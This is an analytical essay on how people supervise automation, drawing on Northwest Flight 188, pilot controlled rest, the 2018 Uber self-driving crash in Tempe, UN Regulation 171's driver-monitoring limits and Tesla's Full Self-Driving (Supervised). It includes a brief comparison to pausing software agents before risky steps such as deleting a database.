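The captain thought the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes, but the aircraft was out of radio contact for about 1 hour 17 minutes. The pilots' own accounts are the only source for what happened in the cockpit, because the voice recorder held just the last 30 minutes, which began on the final approach. Both pilots said neither had fallen asleep.

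They missed a series of text messages from the airline and at least nine messages about the aircraft's position. When investigators recreated the flight in a simulator, none of these alerts made a sound. Shortly after 8 p.m. the autopilot reached the end of its programmed route and held its heading. About 12 minutes later, a flight attendant called to ask when they would land, and the captain saw from his display that they were near Eau Claire, Wisconsin.

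Air traffic controllers might have caught the mistake early, but they took almost 30 minutes to identify the flight as out of contact. Two of them had just handed over to colleagues at a shift change, and controllers had no standard way to record whether an aircraft had checked in on its new frequency.

The aircraft was in cruise, so the sterile cockpit rule did not forbid the conversation or the laptops. Federal regulations did require the crew to stay in radio contact, and the airline's policy banned portable electronic devices in the cockpit. But company policy doesn't have the force of law, as the FAA pointed out in 1981 when airlines asked it to rely on their internal procedures.

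### The ban on personal devices

In 2012 Congress banned pilots from using devices for personal purposes while operating an aircraft, and the FAA published the matching rule in the Federal Register (2014). The ban applies to pilots at their stations from the moment the aircraft starts to taxi until it parks at the gate. It covers laptops and personal wireless devices, including phones, tablets, e-readers and music players, whoever owns them. Pilots may still use devices to operate the aircraft, or for emergency, safety-related or employment-related communications, if they follow FAA-approved procedures.

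This would have kept the pilots of Flight 188 from opening the laptops, which held their attention and could block the main flight displays. It would not have prevented the missed frequency change, which probably happened before either laptop was open, and it still permits a long conversation about schedules in cruise. Adding sound to the alerts might have helped as much, since driving experiments found that people who are reading can miss a purely visual alert. Delta said it would let dispatchers attach a sound to some messages.

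Pilots who opposed the ban said they had for decades stayed alert on long flights with newspapers, books and crosswords, and that e-readers and tablets were replacing these. The Federal Register notice agrees that mentally engaging activities help in cruise. It justifies the ban with a study of synthetic vision, a computer-generated view of the outside world, in which realistic three-dimensional displays held pilots' attention too strongly. The study is weak evidence against reading a page of text on an e-reader, especially when the same text on paper remains legal in cruise.

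One commenter proposed letting one pilot use a device as long as the other did not. The FAA replied that the law applied to both pilots at all times. The ban is easier to check than a rule about attention, but the FAA still relies on inspectors who review airlines' manuals and ride along on flights, and pilots are probably more careful when an inspector is in the cockpit.

The ban is also limited to the larger airline operations under Part 121 of the regulations. In 2011, a medical helicopter ran out of fuel and crashed in Missouri, killing all four people on board. The pilot had been texting before and during the flight. The NTSB asked the FAA to extend the ban to such operators, but the FAA replied that this went beyond its proposal and might come later.

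### Letting one pilot sleep

Many regulators outside the United States allow controlled rest, in which one pilot takes a short nap in the cockpit seat during cruise while the other flies. This is separate from the planned rest on long flights with extra crew, when pilots leave the cockpit to sleep in a bunk or a cabin seat.

The UK CAA's *GM1 NCC.GEN.106(d) Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority*, guidance for non-commercial operators from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, gives a full set of conditions:

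- Only one pilot rests at a time, strapped in and with the seat positioned away from the controls.
- The rest lasts no more than 45 minutes, to keep actual sleep to about 30 minutes and limit deep sleep.
- For 20 minutes afterwards, the pilot who rested may not have sole control of the aircraft.
- The rest ends at least 30 minutes before the descent begins.
- In a two-pilot crew, something has to keep the other pilot awake, such as an alarm, a system that monitors activity or frequent checks by cabin crew.

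A full 45-minute rest therefore has to start at least 75 minutes before the descent. The crew can plan this only because they know when the descent will begin. The pilot who stays awake should also avoid any change to the aircraft's systems that would normally need a cross-check by a colleague.

Controlled rest is meant for unexpected tiredness. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) explains in *FAQ n.47640* that airlines cannot use it to justify a longer duty period. For private operators, the Canadian Aviation Regulations (2014) require a written programme and training before any pilot may take controlled rest.

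*Controlled Rest on the Flight Deck* (Fatigue Countermeasures Working Group, 2018) lists Australia, Canada, China, Europe, Israel, New Zealand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates among the places where regulators permitted controlled rest for at least some operators. India allowed it only on flights of three hours or more. Regulators in the United States, Japan and Brazil did not endorse it for commercial flights, although the US Air Force and Coast Guard permitted it. *Controlled Rest* (Hilditch and Flynn-Evans, 2019) likewise describes it as approved in most countries but not by the FAA.

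### What pilots do in cruise

The main argument for controlled rest is that pilots fall asleep anyway. In the late 1980s, NASA researchers studied 21 pilots on ocean crossings of roughly 10 to 14 hours, using brain recordings to detect sleep. One group had a planned 40-minute chance to nap in their seats, and the other had none. The Fatigue Countermeasures Working Group reports that four of the nine pilots without a planned nap fell asleep in cruise, five times in total and sometimes for more than 10 minutes.

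Pilots in the nap group slept in 93% of their nap opportunities, for 26 minutes on average. They later reacted faster and had fewer lapses on a vigilance test. Pilots who had not napped were twice as likely to have a microsleep, a very brief sleep, during critical phases such as descent and landing.

The groups were small, and each crew had two pilots and a flight engineer, so two people stayed awake while one napped. The same was true in a later study of 59 pilots on North Atlantic flights, who slept in less than 60% of their opportunities to nap. In a modern crew of two, nobody is left to notice if the second pilot also dozes off. There is a strong case that napping improves alertness during landing, but these studies provide little evidence about how safe the cockpit is during the nap.

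Bans don't seem to stop pilots from napping. In one US survey, 56% of responding regional airline crew said they had been on a flight where a pilot had arranged to take a nap, although the FAA does not authorise it. An informal nap has no agreed length or recovery time, and the pilots may not agree on who is responsible for what. The Working Group also cite a survey in which 90% of respondents said controlled rest had significant safety benefits, but all 35 worked for operators that already used it.

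Even where controlled rest is permitted, pilots don't always follow the procedure. A Canadian investigation found that in 2011 a pilot napped for longer than 40 minutes and skipped the recovery period, and that the aircraft pitched abruptly because the pilot was still disoriented from sleep. One operator told researchers that crews mostly skip parts of the procedure because it has too many steps. A NASA presentation reports that about half of flights contained controlled rest and that pilots still fall asleep unintentionally where it is legal. Such frequent use is hard to reconcile with *Controlled Rest on the Flight Deck* (2023) by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, which advises that controlled rest be exceptional and treats routine use as a sign of an underlying fatigue problem.

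### Why phases work in a cockpit

Rules that change with the phase of flight suit airliners because pilots know which phase they are in. The altimeter shows when they pass 10,000 feet, and they plan the start of the descent in advance. A car's map shows an upcoming motorway exit but not a sudden hazard. A software agent is more like an airliner than a car in this respect, because some of its dangerous steps, such as deleting a database, are recognisable beforehand. Its designers can therefore make it stop and ask before taking them.

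Pilots in cruise also usually have time to respond to a problem. Flight 188 went unsupervised for over an hour without harm, because holding altitude and heading at 37,000 feet is reasonably safe until fuel or traffic becomes a problem. Some emergencies, such as a sudden loss of cabin pressure, leave much less time, and India does not allow controlled rest on routes that need a planned escape path for that event. A driver may have ten seconds or less to respond to any emergency. An AI agent can wait all night for approval once it has paused, but while it is running it can delete files faster than anyone can read what it is doing.

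The second pilot handles emergencies that leave no time to wake the other pilot or let them recover from sleep. The UK CAA's *CAT.OP.MPA.210 Crew members at stations* therefore requires airlines to keep at least one qualified pilot at the controls at all times. Drivers usually have no such backup, because most cars have only one set of controls and the passenger may not be able to drive. A programmer running an agent usually works alone too, though an employer could assign a second person for risky jobs. That person would need a separate task, because two people can be distracted together. The pilots of Flight 188 were both trained, awake and in their seats, but they were absorbed in the same conversation.

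## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a phone ban that was not enforced

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's self-driving test cars carried two employees. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other followed the car's path on a laptop and took notes. Uber then cut the crew to one. About five months later, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, had been looking down instead of at the road.

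The most detailed account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber intended the car, a modified Volvo XC90, to drive itself on mapped routes at roughly Level 4. But the software was still in development, so Vasquez had to watch the road continuously, as the driver of a Level 2 car must.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), or 20 metres per second. The distances below are approximate, and most are calculated from the speeds the car recorded.

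| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 115 m | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 107 m | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 100 m | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 80 to 52 m | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 50 m | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
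| 1.5 | 28 m | It classifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 22 m | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and registers an emergency, but holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | 18 m | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 4 m | The system sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | 0.3 m | Vasquez turns the wheel |

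Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for that situation. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

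An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before the impact, and the NTSB calculates that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. That limit looks cautious, because the NTSB seems to have subtracted the braking time from the 3.9 seconds as if the car kept its speed while braking. Police tests of the car's brakes imply a stopping distance of about 22 metres, which would extend the limit to roughly 2.6 seconds. The driver looked up with 18 metres left, which was too late to stop by either estimate.

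Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Newsday (2023), and the car's video shows Herzberg only in the last two seconds. But investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much further than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the same car spotted a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres away. The test shows that Herzberg was visible, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew where to look, so it doesn't show how soon a normal driver would have noticed her.

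### What the operator was doing, and what the rules said

Vasquez's phone account streamed a television show throughout the 39 minutes the car spent on public roads. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving, or almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB found she had put her phone before setting off. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

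In the final three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Drivers in takeover experiments needed an average of 2.25 seconds to respond, even in urgent situations. If a hazard appeared at the start of a three-second glance, a driver would therefore take about 5.25 seconds to respond, longer than the 3.9 seconds available after the curve.

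Newsday reports that, according to her lawyers, she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, not at the show playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat. She had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no input at that time. If the lawyers were right, she was working instead of watching a show, but her eyes were still off the road.

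Uber banned operators from using a phone or texting while operating a car, and classed phone use as a "critical" infraction, punishable by dismissal. Operators also had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Trainers covered the phone policy in the first week, and it appeared in a booklet, though operators did not sign it separately. Arizona law also prohibited drivers from watching images on a display, with some exceptions.

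### Three safeguards that Uber removed or left unused

Uber could have found out that Vasquez was breaking the rule. Every test car had a camera that recorded the operator, but nothing in the car warned an operator who looked away. Managers said they made spot-checks, but these were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

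Managers made few checks, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they still found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, which should have worried them. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, despite the rule that critical infractions led to dismissal. With so few checks, there is no way to tell how many more operators were using their phones.

Uber's switch from two operators per car to one also removed a possible witness. Uber made the change after installing a tablet that simplified note-taking, and said the change let it run more test cars. The second operator had mainly taken notes and would not have seen every hazard, but would almost certainly have noticed the driver watching a television show and might have reminded the driver to watch the road. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet.

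The third safeguard was Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Uber's own emergency braking was weaker. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or too abruptly, the software waited one second before responding, in case the alarm was false, and did not alert the operator. If the car still could not avoid the crash within those limits, the software slowed it only gently.

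When the system registered the emergency, the car would have had to brake at about 8.5 m/s² to stop before reaching Herzberg, close to the most it could manage on that road. Steady braking at 7 m/s² would still have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to roughly 30 km/h. The limit on how abruptly the car could start braking, which Uber had also chosen, would have prevented much of that reduction.

Volvo simulated its own system in 20 versions of Herzberg's movement. The system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, found on a closed course that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber later fixed the interference between the two systems by changing the frequency of its radars.

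### Probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because Vasquez, distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip, failed to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

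The vote was 3–0, according to Insurance Journal (2019). It quotes the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. His remark sounds more critical of the company than the formal finding. The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, so "probable cause" is not a judgment of who is to blame.

Its recommendations were all addressed to institutions:

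- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, should require companies testing automated cars to submit safety self-assessments. It should then evaluate them, including how the company monitors its operators' attention.
- Arizona should require an application before testing, with a plan for inattentive operators, and have experts review it.
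- The association of state motor vehicle administrators should encourage other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish setting up a formal safety management system.

### The prosecution

Maricopa County, where the crash happened, passed the decision on charges to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa's prosecutors had worked with Uber. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). The attorney returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

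Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday reports. The offence could be reclassified from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, according to Fortune (2019).

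### Was the breach her fault or a predictable result of the job?

The case against Vasquez is straightforward. The prosecutor told the court that "the defendant had one job and one job only." Vasquez was trained, showed no sign of fatigue and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She knew about the phone ban, and according to the NTSB she had the phone in position before the drive began, so this was more than a momentary lapse.

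Her lawyer argued that with a single employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". Marc Green similarly argues on the website Visual Expert that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful loops. He objects that the NTSB described this problem but still named the operator as the cause. The NTSB did write in its report that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse at it as failures become rarer.

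*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system at the expense of a person who had little control over it. Safety advocates quoted by Streetsblog (2020) raised a similar objection when prosecutors charged only Vasquez and not her employer, the carmaker or the designers of the road.

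Elish's idea only partly fits Tempe. Vasquez had considerable control over the car, since she could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake. But she had no say in how many people were in the car, whether anyone checked the recordings or when the software would brake. Green's argument is also better at explaining a wandering mind than Vasquez's decision to start streaming a television show before the car left the garage.

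Both views can be right. Staff who break a rule are responsible even if their employer could predict that some would. But an employer that can predict this also has a duty of its own, and Uber could have predicted it from 18 known violations. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed "complacency" to Uber as well as to Vasquez, because the company had dropped the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

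Uber's phone ban set out the overseer's duty but did not ensure that it was carried out. That would have required monitoring to catch a breach, a second person to interrupt it, or a fallback that braked hard when the operator did not. A company that cannot provide any of these should assume that some operators will look away, and limit the car's speed or routes accordingly.

### Test driving since the crash

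Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with most of these safeguards in place. Two operators rode in each car, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber's own system no longer held back braking in an emergency. Operators signed the phone policy separately and spent at most four hours per shift in the driver's seat. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Some cars on sale now have similar cameras.

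A chime alone might not have saved Herzberg, because if it had sounded three seconds into Vasquez's last glance, Vasquez would have had less than two seconds to start braking. The report to a supervisor could have mattered more. Vasquez's 26.5-second glance happened more than 20 minutes earlier, so a supervisor reading the reports as they came in would have had time to tell her to stop driving.

Uber also limited its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. With the braking measured in Tempe, the car could stop in about 7 metres from that speed, compared with 22 metres from 44 mph. Under Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance, which the crash influenced, a company testing above 25 mph should have a second operator in the front of the car or give a single operator enhanced training. The state's permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there had one by late 2019, and all used two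 operators.

California required permits and special training, and the operator had to be either driving or actively monitoring the car. Arizona still had barely any requirements when the NTSB reported in November 2019, and even after the Tempe crash it treated an operator on board as a sufficient safeguard. A company testing an empty car had to declare in writing that the car could bring itself to a reasonably safe state after a failure, but a company with an operator on board had only to follow the ordinary traffic rules.

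Federal guidance from NHTSA was only voluntary, and it encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring an operator's attention was reasonable. An undated BTW Media article reports that the recommendations on self-assessments are still on NHTSA's open list. If so, what a test operator may do behind the wheel still depends mainly on the state and the employer.

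## Cars that need a watching driver: UN Regulation 171 and Tesla

Anyone who buys a car with Level 2 automation takes on much the same job as Uber's test operators, but without their training or a supervisor. Level 2 systems are "eyes-on", meaning the driver must watch them continuously. UN Regulation 171 requires the car to check that the driver is watching, warn a driver who isn't, and stop if the warnings have no effect.

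The regulation binds manufacturers. According to its introduction, it sets no requirements for drivers, and it contains no list of forbidden activities. Whether a driver may hold a phone therefore depends on national traffic law, but the regulation limits how long the driver can look at the phone before the car has to react.

### How a car measures attention

The original United Nations text defines a disengaged driver as one whom the system determines to be unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. No sensor measures that directly, so the regulation relies on availability monitoring, which usually uses a camera to sense whether a person is present, awake and able to respond. In practice, the car checks where the driver's hands are and where the driver is looking.

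The test for the hands is simply whether they are on the steering wheel. For the eyes, the manufacturer must list which areas are relevant to driving and when. A side mirror would presumably count before a lane change. The dashboard and instrument panel never count, so five seconds spent looking at the speedometer are five seconds of looking away. The car can use head position if it cannot determine the driver's gaze, or if head position shows sooner that the driver has turned away.

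A driver who looks back at the road counts as engaged again after a period that depends on the situation but is at least 200 milliseconds, about as long as a reader's eyes rest on one word. That minimum may be enough time to notice brake lights ahead, but it is hardly enough to work out what the cars in the next lane are doing.

If a 200-millisecond look back were always enough, a driver could spend 96% of the time looking at a message without looking away for five seconds at a stretch. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by requiring a longer look back or warning the driver immediately. Manufacturers choose the details, so two approved cars may respond differently to the same driver.

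The same time limit applies to texting, choosing music on a screen and looking for a dropped toy, because they all take the driver's eyes off the road. Drivers can still listen to podcasts and hold conversations. The limit depends only on how long a driver looks away, not on how absorbing the activity is or how long the driver then needs to understand the traffic.

### From a look away to a stopped car

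When a driver looks away from the road at speeds above 10 km/h, the car has at most 5 seconds to ask them to look back. The request must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or something similar, unless the car can establish that the driver has seen the visual one. If the driver still doesn't look back, the car must make the request more insistent within another 3 seconds.

Within 5 seconds of that escalation, the car must issue a direct control alert, an instruction to take over the steering immediately. If the driver remains disengaged, the car must begin its fallback, a safe stop, no later than 10 seconds after the first escalated request. Cars that can change lanes when the driver confirms must also be able to change lanes during this stop on a motorway, to move to a slower or emergency lane where that is safe.

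The table shows these limits as distances travelled at a steady 130 km/h. It also includes the stricter limits that a later amendment introduced for hands-off driving on motorways.

| Latest point at which the car must act | Hands-on driving | Hands-off driving |
|---|---|---|
| First request to look at the road | 5 s, 181 m | 3.5 s, 126 m |
| More insistent request | 8 s, 289 m | 6.5 s, 235 m |
| Direct control alert | 13 s, 469 m | 11.5 s, 415 m |
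| Start of the safe stop | 18 s, 650 m | 16.5 s, 596 m |

In the worst case, the car travels 650 metres before it begins to stop. Braking at 4 m/s², the normal limit in UN Regulation 157, would add another 163 metres. The 650 metres assumes the latest permitted times, but a manufacturer may warn earlier or skip stages.

During those 18 seconds, the car continues to steer and keep its distance. It must also have automatic emergency braking, which the assistance system may not switch off. The danger comes from hazards that the car fails to recognise, and for those the first 5 seconds matter more than the full 18.

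If such a hazard appears just as the driver looks down, the car may travel 181 metres before the first request. If the driver then takes 2.25 seconds to respond, the average in urgent takeover experiments, the car travels another 81 metres, and hard braking takes 81 more. The driver can stop in time only if the hazard was at least 340 metres away when it appeared. Many drivers will look up sooner without a request, but the regulation doesn't require them to.

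Drivers who take their hands off the wheel have more time, provided they watch the road. The car can wait 10 seconds before requesting that they put them back, another 10 before escalating the request and 10 more before starting to stop.

### Hands-off driving and other amendments

The first set of amendments, the 01 series, appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) in September 2025. It no longer requires the car to prompt drivers to hold the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h, but the car must react sooner when they look away. The limit on looking away stays at 5 seconds up to 60 km/h, then falls steadily to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h, so it is about 4.1 seconds at 100 km/h.

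The shorter limit only partly makes up for the higher speed. A car covers 83 metres in 5 seconds at 60 km/h, but 126 metres in 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. A limit of 2.3 seconds at the higher speed would keep the distance at 83 metres.

If the car detects that the driver will soon need to hold the wheel, it must prompt the driver to do so at least 5 seconds beforehand. If it detects this less than 5 seconds ahead, it must generally issue a direct control alert. Manufacturers must show that drivers can cope with these late alerts. They must allow at least 1 second for a driver to respond and grasp the wheel, unless they can prove that the situation is controllable anyway.

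One second might be realistic for an alert driver with empty hands who has already seen the problem. It is optimistic for anyone else, especially a driver who first has to put something down. During hands-off driving, the required checks cover the driver's eyes but not what is in their hands, so a driver who watches the road while holding a sandwich passes.

The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union also makes it harder for drivers to get by with brief glances at the road. If a driver responds to a request but then looks away again for at least a second within the next two seconds, the car must repeat the request immediately. In hands-off driving, the car must also issue a request if the driver's gaze has not moved for a significant time. This might catch someone staring blankly ahead, and is probably the closest the regulation comes to detecting a wandering mind.

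Drivers who keep ignoring the road now lose the system sooner. The original version required manufacturers to disable it for the rest of the drive, but let them wait until the car had begun two safe stops. Under the 01 series, the car must disable it for at least 30 minutes after one such stop, after two direct control alerts caused by prolonged inattention, or after three escalated requests within half an hour.

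If these rules had applied to Uber's car in Tempe, the lockout might have kept the system off at the time of the crash. About 23 minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds, which was long enough to reach the safe stop. But an early warning would probably have made her look up, and the system would have stayed on.

The UN forum adopted a second set of amendments, the 02 series, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The amendments also let the car start manoeuvres by itself on roads other than motorways, and during hands-off driving. For example, the car can overtake on a motorway without the driver's approval while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

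Some governments had doubts, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each phase was meant to add new uses, not to correct safety deficiencies. That explains why the amendments came so quickly, but it isn't evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but warned that the new features might bring these systems too close to automated driving.

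GlobalAutoRegs records a further proposal to allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like roads". It also lists a draft definition of these roads, which requires at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions and no level crossings or junctions. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China objected that the concept did not fit its road classification, and Norway asked what the safety benefit would be. The working party sent the proposal, with changes, to a vote due in November 2026.

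### What drivers do when the car steers

The regulation is based on the assumption that drivers will look away more when the car does most of the driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025) tested this in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* by pooling 41 studies with 1,482 participants. All the studies compared Level 2 automation with manual driving, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators.

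Drivers looked away from the road more with the automation on, a medium effect of 0.51 on a scale that works like Cohen's d. The effect appeared for glances at the instrument panel and elsewhere off the road, and it did not differ significantly between real roads and simulators. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had left out studies with less striking results.

The evidence that drivers do more side activities, such as using their phones, with the automation on is weaker than the evidence that they look around more. The overall increase in side activities was small, with an effect of 0.28, and most of it came from three simulator samples, where the effect was 0.76. In the seven samples from real roads it was 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance. There were also signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller still.

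Averages may hide what happens once people get used to a system. Several of the studies that Vasta and Biondi review found no overall difference in side activities but did find one in particular groups or periods:

- Naujoks and colleagues tested 32 drivers on the road. Only those with previous experience of Level 2 systems did more side activities when the automation was on.
- Reagan and colleagues followed ten drivers for four weeks. They handled their phones more with the automation on, but only in the later part of the study.
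- Noble and colleagues recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, they spent more time looking away, and they were more likely to browse on a phone.

Dunn and colleagues recorded two groups of drivers for at least a year each and got mixed results. The group of 30 did more visual or manual side activities with the automation on, but the group of 120 did not. Cooper and colleagues found that drivers did fewer side activities when they could choose whether to use the automation than when researchers told them which mode to use, so part of the effect in experiments may come from the instructions. But an experimenter rode along in many of the studies, and few people will scroll on their phones with a researcher in the car.

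Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in mental workload between Level 2 driving and driving by hand. But in studies where participants also had a second task, they rated driving by hand as more demanding. This might explain why drivers are tempted to pick up a phone with the automation on, since doing both feels easier than it would when driving by hand. Vasta and Biondi suggest that boredom also contributes, because drivers look for something else to do when driving demands too little of them.

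US guidelines from 2013 identify distracting tasks on a car's built-in devices using limits of 2 seconds for a single glance and 12 seconds in total. Some researchers consider those limits too strict. The limits are for designing screens, whereas UN Regulation 171 sets the latest moment for a warning, so the numbers need not match. Still, under the regulation a driver can look away for more than twice the American limit for a single glance before the car has to react.

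It is harder to establish whether warnings change any of this. Vasta and Biondi compared only driving with and without automation, and left out trials of new software and of training. Drivers might learn from warnings to watch the road, but they might also learn exactly how long they can look away. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to record drivers' glances for months, with different warning times, and check whether the glances get shorter or just end shortly before the warning. The lockout gives drivers a reason not to test the limit, at least if they would miss the system.

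### Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's system can change lanes and make turns, so it covers far more of an ordinary journey than lane keeping on a motorway, but it is still a Level 2 system. On its support page, Tesla requires the driver to monitor the road and warns that none of the features can replace an attentive person (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). Tesla added "Supervised" to the system's name after California regulators accused the company of misleading customers.

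Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has described the system differently, replying to a question on X in December 2025 that the latest version let drivers text, depending on the traffic around them. Nearly every US state bans texting while driving, and someone supervising a Level 2 system is still driving. A driver who relies on Musk's reply can therefore be fined, even if the car allows texting.

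Tesla also promotes the system to older people. In July 2026, it posted a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses it to run errands and visit her family. Lawyers quoted by Osmonbekov object that people who need the system because of slow reactions, poor sight or memory problems are ill-suited to supervise it. Takeover experiments found no consistent effect of age, but they presumably included few people with failing sight or memory.

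The car tracks the driver's eyes, head and steering, but some drivers defeat this monitoring. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners who post videos of themselves asleep, playing a video game or typing on a laptop while the car drives. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted, 17 of them posted in 2026. NBC News also found that drivers in California had received 13 citations.

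We can't tell from these numbers how common such behaviour is. People post videos to get attention, which favours extreme cases, but most people who doze off at the wheel don't film themselves. The videos do show that the monitoring can fail long enough for a driver to sleep. One owner who sleeps while the system drives told NBC News, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, responded with a letter asking whether Tesla's monitoring works and what federal regulators intend to do. He demanded answers from the transportation secretary by 30 September 2026. No reply appears to have been published.

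His letter also criticised a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. Krishnamoorthi wrote that this raised "a fundamentally different safety question" from whether the camera works. FSD may keep drowsy drivers from leaving their lane, which Tesla could argue makes them safer. Flynn-Evans and colleagues found that people get sleepier supervising automation than driving by hand, so the message may also make drivers less able to deal with the car's mistakes. Advising them to stop and rest would avoid this trade-off.

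NHTSA had already opened a related investigation in 2025, after reports of Teslas running red lights and driving against traffic with the system on. The agency initially identified six crashes at red lights, four of which caused injuries. Osmonbekov reports that the investigation covers whether drivers had any warning or "adequate time" to respond. This is the time-budget condition applied to a Level 2 car. If a car that has stopped at a red light suddenly drives into the junction, even a driver who is watching may have only a second or two to brake, and stricter monitoring would do little to help.

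Courts may also affect what Tesla promises. In 2025, a jury in Miami ordered the company to pay $243 million after finding that Autopilot, its more basic system, was partly responsible for a fatal crash.

### The Dutch approval

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under UN Regulation 171. Popa reports that the approval took eighteen months, 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe and checks against more than 400 requirements. Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before switching the system on. That is more instruction than most car buyers get, but Vasquez also knew the rules and had weeks of training.

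Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia then accepted the Dutch certificate without testing the system themselves, so by September 2026 it was legal in six EU countries. Mutual recognition spares manufacturers from repeating the same tests in every country, and it makes sense if the first authority has done its job well. But RDW's assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so researchers in the other five countries can't check how RDW tested the driver monitoring or how often test drivers had to intervene.

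American experience is of limited use in judging the European version, because the software and its warning times may differ between markets and a European car has to comply with the regulation's limits. Videos of sleeping drivers in the United States therefore don't prove that the European version would let someone sleep, but they are a good reason to test whether it would, with tired people on drives long enough for them to doze off.

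### Should monitoring loosen as the cars improve?

Musk's reply about texting implies that a better system needs less supervision. A reasonable argument for this is that if the car seldom makes a dangerous mistake, a few seconds of inattention will seldom coincide with one. Frequent warnings also annoy people, and some may switch the system off and drive by hand while looking at their phones anyway. The UN amendments partly follow this logic. They drop the requests to hold the wheel on motorways but tighten the limit on looking away.

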